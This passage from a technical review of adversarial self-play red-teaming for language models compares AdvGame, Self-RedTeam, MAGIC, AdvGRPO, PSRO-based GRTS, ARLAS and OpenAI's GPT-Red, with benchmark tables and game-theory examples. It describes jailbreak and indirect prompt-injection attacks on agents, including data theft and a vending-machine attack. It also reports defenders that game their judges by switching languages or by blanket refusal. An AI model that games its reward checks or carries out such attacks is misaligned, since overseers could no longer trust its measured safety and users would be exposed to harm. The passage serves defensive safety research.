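| | | AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | each benchmark's recommended classifier | Original | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
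| | | AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The original model's WildJailbreak failure rate varies by 17 points between evaluations, so only figures from the same evaluation are comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues copy the Self-RedTeam and AdvGame results from Paulus and colleagues and report that AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench, with an attack success rate of 4.7%. But the original model's rate was 18.8% in the AdvGRPO evaluation and 31.6% in the AdvGame evaluation, so AdvGRPO cut the rate by 75% and AdvGame cut it by 85%.

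Only Self-RedTeam's developers found a gain on DAN. The other two groups ran the publicly released model and found almost no change. The judge may explain the difference, or the released model may differ from the one behind the published figures.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Self-RedTeam's gains come only from overfitting to WildGuard, the judge used in training. They trained another copy with Qwen3Guard as the judge and scored it with WildGuard. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time against this copy, compared with 48.9% against the one trained with WildGuard. Tests with X-Teaming and PAIR, which also used other judges, still showed improvements. These results are good evidence that the gains are real, but weaker evidence of their size.

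The results for MAGIC suggest that the size of the safety gain depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard for both training and most of the evaluation. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, Qwen3Guard classified 25.0% of the original model's replies and 1.9% of MAGIC's as failures. In a separate test on HarmBench requests without adversarial rewriting, GPT-4o's figures were 25.6% and 13.4%. The two judges' failure rates are nearly equal for the original model but differ by a factor of seven for MAGIC, which was trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge. The tests may also have differed in other ways, but overfitting to Qwen3Guard would produce this pattern.

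Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero when more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request were outside the Latin alphabet, because the defender could easily evade the judge by switching languages.

Attacks that adapt to the defender raise the failure rates again. With GPT-4o as judge, PAIR succeeded against MAGIC 25.3% of the time, down from 44.4% for the original model, and AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated method, succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%. AdvGame did better against PAIR, failing 7.2% of the time, down from 45.0%. AdvGame failed 25.3% of the time against GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find adversarial strings that needn't be readable. Self-RedTeam failed slightly less often, at 23.4%. AdvGame never trained on unreadable prompts, because its KL penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary text.

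The increase in refusals of harmless prompts varies by model. AdvGame's Llama version answered 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%, a much larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly decreased" suggests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it answered 88.0%, up from 84.4%, so the new refusals are concentrated on disguised prompts. Paulus and colleagues also trained a Llama version of Self-RedTeam from its public code. It answered 72.8% of the same prompts, far below the 93.6% that its developers report.

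AdvGRPO's 10-point loss is likely due to its design. The attacker rewrites only the harmful training requests, and the defender receives the harmless ones in plain form. Every disguised prompt in training is therefore harmful, so the defender can learn to refuse whatever looks disguised. AdvGRPO answered 93.6% of the XSTest prompts, only 2 points fewer than the original model.

### How much the game itself contributes

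A defender could improve because its opponent is also learning or because of other parts of the training. Paulus and colleagues removed one part of AdvGame at a time and measured attack success on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
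| No parameter averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker learns to write prompts in the right format but not to make them succeed. Training against it still achieves 87% of the full method's reduction on WildJailbreak and nearly all of it on HarmBench. Training the attacker to succeed halves the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, but the judge and the averaging matter more.

The single-reply judge also made monitoring during training unreliable. Rewards on held-out prompts looked better with it than with the pairwise judge, while benchmark results got worse. The models had learned to exploit the judge. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that a better reward model might close part of this gap.

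In MAGIC's ablation, continuing to train the attacker alongside the defender made the defender more helpful but less robust to WildJailbreak attacks. Attack success was 19.8% with the full method and 12.7% with a frozen attacker that had already learned to attack. The full method answered 96.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts and 94.5% of those on XSTest, compared with 91.6% and 81.2% with the frozen attacker, and its AlpacaEval score was 33.2 against 23.5. The attacker is rewarded when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, so an attacker that keeps learning probably keeps finding harmless prompts that the defender refuses, and the defender then learns to answer them.

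Sampling noise may account for some of these differences. Bullwinkel and colleagues, unusually, repeated their ablation with three random seeds. Their full method had a WildJailbreak attack success rate of 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points between seeds. Without the attacker's early training, the rate was 32.1%, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. The 8-point difference between AdvGame's fixed and learning attackers is not far outside such variation, but the differences of 22 points for the judge and 41 points for the averaging are far outside it.

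These experiments don't show whether one shared network is worse than two. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO and scores replies one at a time, like Self-RedTeam, but keeps separate networks and non-zero-sum goals. Attacks on it succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, compared with 16.8%, 41.1% and 36.3% for Self-RedTeam in the same evaluation. Separate networks may explain part of the 19-point difference on WildJailbreak, but the judge and the attacker's goals also differ, and neither AdvGame's nor MAGIC's main ablation changes only the number of networks. Self-RedTeam's practical advantage is that it needs no more GPU memory than training a defender alone, though it takes 44% to 48% more time, not counting the training on old replies.

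Wen and colleagues tested attackers from different points in training against defenders from different points. The attackers improved early on, the defenders then caught up, and the results levelled off. The researchers interpret this as the game approaching an equilibrium, but a plateau is weak evidence for that. AutoDAN-Turbo had a 54.7% success rate against the finished defender, which shows that better attackers exist.

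### Whether the attacker keeps finding new attacks

A live attacker is useful only if its attacks cover many of the defender's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained in self-play with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. Against the fixed defender, one tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 against the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

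They attribute this to the defender's continued learning, which blocks each successful tactic and pushes the attacker to try others. But the self-play attacker without hidden reasoning had the lowest diversity of all, even though its defender was also learning. A learning defender was therefore not enough to keep the attacks varied.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few fictional framings. Their controlled test used a fixed defender, GPT-4.1, so the finding agrees with Self-RedTeam's result for fixed defenders. Rewarding the attacker for less predictable wording raised the average distance between its attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut its success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second method kept the wording unpredictable without lowering the success rate, but the attacker's strategies stayed as narrow as before. Both methods act on the choice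 of individual tokens, which an attacker can vary while repeating the same idea.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with GRPO, using success as its only reward, while training the defender, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with DPO. The study measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. After 24 attacker updates, diversity had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while the attackers' first-try success against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. Part of the drop in diversity came from attacks growing longer, since longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. After an adjustment for length, diversity was about 0.7.

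The study had no fixed-defender run to compare with. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, supplied one.

| Run | Diversity after 12 attacker updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Learning defender, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The learning defender delayed the narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. In the last few updates of that run, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. The size of the delay is uncertain because each row is a single run and the first two runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before the defender had learned anything. The agreement between these two runs late in training is more convincing because the three earlier runs also ended close together.

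Tava traces the attacks' growing similarity to the reward, which does not favour variety. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first update onwards, and attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than others. Tava uses a KL penalty of strength 0.005. Under the optimal policy for that penalty, a style that succeeds 5 points more often than another has its odds against the other multiplied by $e^{0.05/0.005}=e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training stops well short of that optimum, and some of the difference in success may come from practice, since the attacker gets better at the style it uses most.

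A defender that also learns can reverse the attacker's advantage by learning to block its favoured style, but the attacker's best response is then another narrow set of attacks. As in rock-paper-scissors, play can vary a great deal over time while each player does nearly the same thing at any moment.

How much the defender learns may explain why Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed diverse and Tava's did not. Tava's defender took only about 12 optimisation steps after every second attacker update. At the end the attacker still succeeded in 57% to 65% of its attempts, roughly as often as against the fixed defender, so training put little pressure on it to change style. In Self-RedTeam the defender learned from every round and the attacker's success declined. Self-RedTeam's attacker also had to provoke refusals on harmless seeds, which takes different prompts from those that provoke harmful answers.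 Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the claim that self-play preserves diversity holds for Self-RedTeam with hidden reasoning but can't yet be generalised to co-training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrowing also weakens the defender, and that this is why AdvGRPO still fails on 24.0% of DAN prompts, which look unlike its attacker's. They stop training when the attacker's success rate levels off, because further training risks fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. They propose rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used recently and training it against a varied pool of defenders, but they tested neither.

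## Training against a population of opponents

The attackers in the previous section tended to settle on a few attack styles, and most defenders trained only against the style their attacker was using at the time. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep the policies from earlier rounds and train each new policy against a weighted mixture of them. A small example shows how much this helps and when a developer would have to deploy a mixture of defenders instead of a single model.

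### Three defenders and three styles of attack

Suppose there are three styles of attack, A, B and C, and three defenders. Defender 1 has learned to resist style A, which succeeds against it 10% of the time, while styles B and C succeed 60% of the time. Defender 2 resists only B, and defender 3 only C. PSRO starts with style A and defender 1. The two sides then take turns adding a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture, as the table shows.

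| Attack styles | Defenders | Attack success at the equilibrium of these populations | Success of the best of all three styles against the defenders' mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 60% |
| A, B | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| A, B | 1, 2 | 35% | 60% |
| A, B, C | 1, 2 | 60% | 60% |
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 43.3% | 43.3% |

In the third row, each side uses its two policies half the time. Each attack has a 50% chance of meeting the defender policy that resists it, so the success rate is the average of 10% and 60%, or 35%. An attacker who switches to style C succeeds 60% of the time, a gain of 25 points, so a developer who looked only at the 35% would underestimate the risk.

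The 25 points are the duality gap of the two mixtures in the full game of three styles and three defenders. The value of that game is 43.3%, so the defenders' mixture has an exploitability of 16.7 points. The other 8.3 points come from the attackers' mixture, which defenders 1 and 2 each hold to 35%. In the last row, both sides play each of their policies a third of the time and neither can gain by switching, so the loop stops.

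### When a mixture of defenders is necessary

The last row is an equilibrium only if no better defender exists. Suppose a single network can learn all three defences and hold every style to 10%. PSRO would find it as the best response to the three attackers, and the next equilibrium would use that network alone. The value of the game would then be 10%, so the mixture of three specialists would be exploitable by 33.3 points. Even a weaker network that held each style to 40% would be better than the mixture.

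Rock-paper-scissors has no such all-rounder, because both players move at once and every fixed move loses to another. A defender, however, reads the prompt before it replies. Its reply to style A doesn't constrain its reply to style B, so one policy can in principle combine the best replies of all three specialists. Even if the best strategy is random, as with the three circular replies in the preference game, one language model can play it, because it samples each reply from a probability distribution.

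A developer therefore needs to deploy several defenders only when training can't fit their skills into one network. The network may be too small, it may forget one defence while it learns another, or it may be able to resist all three styles only by refusing too many harmless prompts.

A deployed mixture also protects less than its average against single attempts, because attackers can try again. If the developer draws a new defender for each prompt, an attacker who repeats one style three times succeeds at least once 82% of the time. If each user keeps the same defender, an attacker who tries each style once succeeds 86% of the time. Against the all-round network, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 27% of the time.

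During training, however, a network that never faces style C gets no training signal for resisting it. The all-round defender can replace the mixture of defenders, but it needs varied attackers to learn from.

### The Gamified Red-teaming Solver

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, a paper they later revised, applied PSRO directly to red-teaming. Their Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS) runs the PSRO loop on a population of attackers and a population of defenders, and adds one new policy to each in every pass. (*Code-Space Response Oracles* by Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which a language model writes the strategies inside PSRO as computer programs for games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors.)

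The attacker and defender talk for three rounds. The opening prompt comes from a dataset, and the attacker writes the next two. A toxicity model scores each reply, positive if harmful and negative if safe. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for diversity, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's. All the models have 3 billion parameters and start from StableLM, an open model from Stability AI. Each new attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model and trains on about 20,000 conversations.

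The diversity bonus works on whole policies. GRTS converts each attacker's past outputs into a vector that represents their meaning, and adds up the distances between all pairs of vectors in the population. A new attacker $\pi$ then maximises

$$U(\pi,\sigma) + \tau f(\Pi \cup \{\pi\})$$

where $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is its payoff against the defenders' mixture $\sigma$, $f$ is the sum of distances once $\pi$ has joined the population $\Pi$, and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. If style B succeeds 60% of the time and style C 55%, a large enough bonus makes training choose C when the population already contains attacks like B. The new attacker is then no longer an exact best response. If the bonus differs by at most $F$ between any two policies, choosing by the combined score costs at most $\tau F$ in payoff.

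Ma and colleagues use this to argue that GRTS converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the new policies approach true best responses, and the process becomes a form of the weakened fictitious play described in the first section. The argument has several gaps:

- It covers a rule that blends each new response into the previous strategy with a shrinking weight $\alpha_t$. The algorithm instead adds the response to a population and solves a payoff table.
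- The only condition on the weights is that they shrink faster than $1/\log t$, which is too weak. The weights $\alpha_t = 1/t^2$ satisfy it, but if blending starts at $t=2$, the starting strategy keeps half its weight forever, however bad it is. Weakened fictitious play also requires the weights to add up to infinity.
- It allows for the diversity bonus and for random errors that average out, but not for reinforcement learning that settles on a poor response.

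### How GRTS measured exploitability

Ma and colleagues report that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 passes, and they conclude that GRTS had reached the equilibrium. To measure exploitability, they weight the policies in each population equally, use the payoff table to find how much each side could gain by switching to other policies it already has, and add the two gains.

This calculation doesn't involve training a new opponent. For the two attackers and two defenders in the example, it gives an exploitability of zero, even though style C gains 25 points. The fall to 0.8 means that the existing policies had little left to gain against one another, but it doesn't limit how much a newly trained attacker could gain. The figure is in units of the toxicity model's score, so it doesn't translate into a success rate.

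The same toxicity model served as judge in training and evaluation. It rated some ordinary headlines about a politician as highly harmful, while Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, did not flag them. Ma and colleagues also found that the defender kept earning high rewards by opening with the same stock phrase and refusing. When they tried to filter out refusals with a word list, the defender found other ways to refuse. The game does not reward the defender for being helpful, so the defender's low failure rate may partly reflect blanket refusal.

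### What the early experiments found

With these reservations, the results show why a population can help. During training, the success rate of the opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, and the final attackers succeeded about 10% of the time against the final defenders. Ma and colleagues also trained a defender against one fixed attacker. Its replies to that attacker averaged a toxicity score of −9.65, which is safe. Against an attacker from the GRTS population, the score was +7.43, so the defender had learned to resist only the attacker it trained against.

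They then tested their attackers on open models not used in training. The table shows success rates in the third round of conversation.

| Target model | Attacker before reinforcement learning | Trained against one fixed defender | GRTS, pass 5 | GRTS, pass 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5, 7B | 28% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 31% | 24% | 23% | 56% |
| Mistral Instruct, 7B | 16% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
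| Mixtral Instruct, 8x7B | 9% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 0% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The attacker trained against one defender did worse than the untrained attacker on four of the five models. The attacker from pass 5 was not clearly better, but the one from pass 12 transferred well. Both were individual attackers picked from the population, not the equilibrium mixture. Ma and colleagues explain that an equilibrium is a defensive concept, and that a strategy suited to the target is often enough to find weaknesses. The target models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

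Ma and colleagues also interpret the payoffs as evidence of a "spinning top", a shape that other researchers have proposed for complex games. In such games, strategies of middling strength form many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while the strongest strategies form fewer. Their evidence is that the variance of the payoffs rose and then fell during training. This is not enough to establish that there are cycles, because payoffs also vary among players with one clear ranking, and that variance rises and falls with the differences in the players' strength.

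### Training an agent against every past attacker

Later systems keep the population but drop the payoff table. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, describes one such system, ARLAS. It trains an agent that completes tasks on web pages, such as filling in forms, while holding a user's private data. The attacker adds text to the page that tries to make the agent reveal the data. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from material the agent reads, not from its user.

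The agent trains against attackers drawn uniformly from all earlier checkpoints, so that it doesn't forget old defences. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of reusing attacks that worked on older versions. This amounts to fictitious play on one side only, since only the agent responds to the average of its past opponents. Robinson's theorem requires both players to do so, and therefore doesn't apply here.

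Equal weights also limit the agent's training against the newest attacks. In the last of 15 iterations, the latest attacker appears in only one in 15 of the agent's training episodes. PSRO would give that attacker more weight if the agent were weak against it.

The rewards in Wang and colleagues' game don't always sum to zero, although they call it zero-sum. If the agent leaks data, the attacker gets 1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes its task, the rewards are reversed. If it does neither, both get −1. This is a sensible design because the agent can't do well by refusing to act, but it means that theorems about zero-sum games don't apply.

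On unseen tasks in BrowserGym, a simulated web environment, the final attacker made the original Gemma 3 model (12 billion parameters) leak data 55% of the time and the trained agent 37% of the time. The trained agent also completed 56% of tasks when no attacker was present, up from 38%. When attackers faced agents from the same stage of training, attacks succeeded 2% of the time for the original models, 22% after both had learned from example episodes, and 37% at the end of reinforcement learning, so the attacker improved faster than the agent.

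The best evidence for the population comes from a version of ARLAS in which the agent faced only the latest attacker. The full method's attacker succeeded 41% of the time against that agent and 34% against the agent trained with the population. (The same pairing gave 37% in the other evaluation, an indication of the noise.) Three other results are less favourable:

- On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark for agents, ARLAS lowered attack success only from 6.3% to 5.4%. SPAG, an earlier self-play method that uses no population, also reached 5.4%. This weakens the claim by Wang and colleagues that training against a population is critical for generalisation.
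- The final attacker succeeded 17% of the time against the trained Qwen3 agent (14 billion parameters) and 12% against the untrained one.
- The reported diversity of attacks rose throughout training, but the measure pools the attacks of all checkpoints so far. It can rise even if each attacker uses a single style, as long as the styles differ between checkpoints.

### GPT-Red: one attacker and many defenders

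In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger system with a population of defenders. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker of the same name with about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest safety training run ever documented. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, and its opponents came from a suite of OpenAI's past models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*.

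Most of the training concerned prompt injections. One round of self-play works as follows:

1. Training selects a task, such as research on the web or work on a software project, and one defender.
2. It selects a place where the attacker may write, usually a single tool response, and a goal such as leaking private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on that defender, reads the result and revises the draft. Only the final version counts.
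4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place, and training updates both models.

The rewards are typically asymmetric. The attacker scores if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender scores if it ignores the attack and completes the original task. If the defender ignores the attack but fails the task, neither side scores, so the game is not zero-sum, as in AdvGame and ARLAS. Some simpler tasks, where a program checks whether the defender followed its instructions, use symmetric rewards.

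### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. In the example, style B works as well as any other against defender 1 alone, so the attacker gains nothing by learning a second style. With several defenders that resist different attacks, no single style works on all of them.

In PSRO, the attacker faces a mixture of defenders and can't tell which one it will meet, so against the three specialists no style succeeds more than 43.3% of the time. But during training, GPT-Red can test its drafts on the defender it is about to attack. In the example, it could find out which style that defender resists, choose another, and succeed 60% of the time. Its training therefore rewards skill at probing a particular model, which is also what red-teaming needs.

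To check whether the attacker had learned to adapt to individual defenders, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen defenders and replayed the successful attacks on each defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that it had. They also trained an attacker against one frozen defender. It became better against that defender but worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

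A separate experiment tested whether the attacker needs to learn at all. With a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender, it compared three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its drafts on the defender, and a model trained by self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended most robust against held-out attacks when it trained with the third attacker. Because the experiment used only one defender, it supports using an attacker that learns but provides no evidence about using a population of them.

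Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. If the attacker had been cycling through the same strategies, it would have done worse against some older defenders. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one run on one family of tasks, and it compares the attacker only with defenders from its own training.

### Which parts of PSRO remain

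| Method | Population | Opponents in training | Source of the weights | End product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO | both sides | the other side's mixture | equilibrium of a payoff table | a mixture for each side |
| GRTS | both sides | the other side's mixture | solver applied to a payoff table | a mixture for each side |
| ARLAS | past attackers | all past attackers for the agent, the latest agent for the attacker | equal weights | the latest agent |
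| GPT-Red | defenders | one known defender at a time | chosen with the task | one attacker, whose attacks help train later models |

Like PSRO, GPT-Red uses a population of opponents, but it does not compute an equilibrium mixture or use a payoff table to set training weights. Wallace and colleagues measure how different attackers perform against different defenders, but only to study the training. Without an equilibrium mixture, GPT-Red also lacks PSRO's bound on exploitability. Its success rate against a defender is only a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate.

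The missing parts matter if a developer wants to claim that no attacker can do better, but they may not matter much for finding weaknesses or producing training data.

### How well GPT-Red attacks new targets

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people had attacked AI agents. The goals and environments differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

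On ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

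### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. For GPT-5.6, it added GPT-Red's attacks to the usual mix of capability and safety tasks. GPT-5.6 is therefore a single model trained on varied attacks, like the all-round network in the example.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the robustness generalised by ranking GPT-Red's attacks by strength, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and testing it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each type of task, and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks on these held-out sets. Some failures may come from errors in the tests, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

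The gains were largest against attacks in which the inserted text imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which was trained without strong automated attackers, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, except in one case that the researchers judged a grading error.

GPT-Red's success rate in the competition's scenarios fell with each successive model it attacked and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test left out the other protections that surround a deployed model, so in that respect the figure overstates the danger. It also understates the danger, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6. In PSRO's terms, the defender had been updated, but the next attacker had not yet been trained against it. In the third row of the example, the same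 kind of test would give 35% and miss style C.

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness remains "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns, and on jailbreaks, which try to get harmful content out of a model. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which would then help train the next model. This resembles PSRO's loop with one pass per generation of models, and as with PSRO, there are no guarantees until a new attacker gains little.

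### Results for GPT-6

OpenAI reported further progress in October 2026 with GPT-6 Sol, the version of GPT-6 for paying users. It resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections, which arrive in a user's own message, and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The free version, GPT-6 Luna, resisted 99.79% and 95.80%, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's system card. 鲍 also reports that OpenAI used the GPT-Red method for these tests.

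Cross considers the gap between direct and indirect attacks the most important result for agents that read untrusted material. An indirect attack still succeeds against GPT-6 Sol about once in 35 attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 25% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

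Training a model to ignore planted instructions may also cause a problem similar to over-refusal. According to 鲍, OpenAI separately tested whether the GPT-6 models obey system warnings and found that they sometimes mistook obstacles in the tests for prompt injections. A model that makes this mistake in ordinary use could ignore a legitimate warning.

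## Measuring how exploitable a language model is

Exploitability is the best possible opponent's gain over the value of the game. To measure it, a researcher freezes the policy to give the opponent a fixed target, then trains or searches for the strongest opponent within a stated budget of computing power, queries or attempts. The researcher plays that opponent against the frozen policy in fresh games and reports its gain. The games must be fresh because an opponent selected as the best of many on one set of games got part of its score by luck.

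Searching for an opponent that exploits the policy gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If one opponent gains 12 points, the best possible opponent gains at least 12. If the search finds no such opponent, the policy may be hard to exploit or the search may have been too weak, and the stated search budget helps readers judge which is more likely.

The value of the attacker-defender game is also unknown, because it depends on the best possible defender. Researchers therefore report the attacker's success rate without subtracting the value. This rate equals the attacker's gain over the value if a perfect defender would never fail.

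### Trained opponents for a Liar's Poker agent

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) made this kind of measurement for Solly, an agent that learned a small version of Liar's Poker through self-play. Each player holds three random digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns making higher bids on how often a digit occurs across all hands, until everyone else challenges the last bid. The last bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and otherwise loses one unit to each. Solly's training penalised departures from a reference policy that changed over time, as MPO and COMAL do for language models.

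The researchers froze Solly and trained small neural networks, one for each seat, to win as much as possible against it. Each network trained for up to 1 million steps of play. The table compares these networks with Solly's other opponents in the two-player game.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 | 3 |
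| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 | 3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 | 10 |
| Trained exploiters | 1,000 | 44% | −12 | 3 |

If both players open equally often, the value of this game is zero, so Solly's exploitability is at least about 12 units per 100 hands, subject to sampling error. The results against the language models did not reveal this weakness. The human opponents were Wall Street veterans who had played for high stakes. Their lead was small, and 100 hands were too few to distinguish it from a tie.

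In the three-player game, one exploiter played against two copies of Solly. Out of a maximum of 2 units per round, it won about 1.0 against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better. This is some evidence that the bound is close to Solly's true exploitability, but both exploiters used the same learning algorithm and may have missed the same weaknesses. Testing with a single exploiter also can't show what two opponents could do together. Solly beat o3 one to one but lost slightly to two copies of o3 at the same table, probably because each copy could infer something about the other's hand from its predictable bids.

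### What language-model papers measure instead

Language-model papers rarely train a new opponent against the finished policy. Paulus and colleagues attacked the same defenders in several other ways. In the table, TAP is an automated method that searches a tree of prompts. The last row gives the best lower bound for each defender.

| Attack | Original Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
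| Stored HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Highest | 61.6% | 40.9% | 25.3% |

Stored attacks gave the lowest figure for each of the three defenders. They involve no search against the defender, because HarmBench's developers computed them against other open models. PAIR, TAP and GCG do search against the frozen defender, but Paulus and colleagues ran them at their default settings, which were not designed for any of these defences.

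The co-trained attacker is a doubtful substitute for a best response because it learned against a defender that kept changing and was being trained to resist it. Paulus and colleagues say the defender's robustness against this attacker is to be expected.

Training a fresh attacker against a frozen defender comes closest to the Liar's Poker test. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 as the defender. Their 14-billion-parameter attacker, allowed up to five turns of conversation, succeeded on 59% of AdvBench goals before training and 90% afterwards. The defender and goals stayed the same, so the 31-point rise came entirely from the stronger attacker. SEMA, an earlier attacker built on the same base model, did better on AdvBench (92.5%) but worse on HarmBench (84.5%, against 91% for the new attacker), so neither can be the best response on both sets.

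Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their co-trained AdvGRPO defenders only on stored benchmarks. Their multi-turn attacker succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three other models it had never trained on. Running it against the AdvGRPO defenders would have been a much harder test and would have taken little extra effort.

An attack's success can depend more on how much it adapts to the defence than on which method it uses. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a strengthened version of GCG to attack Llama 3 behind a filter for unreadable text. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when it took the filter into account and 8.0% when it targeted the model alone. Increasing the search budget fivefold raised the 88.0% to 99.3%. One weakened version succeeded 42%, 82% and 4% of the time in three runs that differed only in their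 random seed, so a single failed run is poor evidence of safety.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers gave the attacker a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence holds, not how much computation it takes to break. The success rates aren't comparable across defences, since they tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper.

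Human red-teamers adapt freely, but their skill and effort are hard to quantify as a budget. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the stored attacks succeeded in none. Human and automated attacks can find different weaknesses, so the higher figure is the better lower bound on exploitability.

### Duality gaps and win rates in preference games

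In a small preference game with a known table of win rates, exploitability needs no search. Chen, Zhou and colleagues give the duality gap of a policy $\pi$ as

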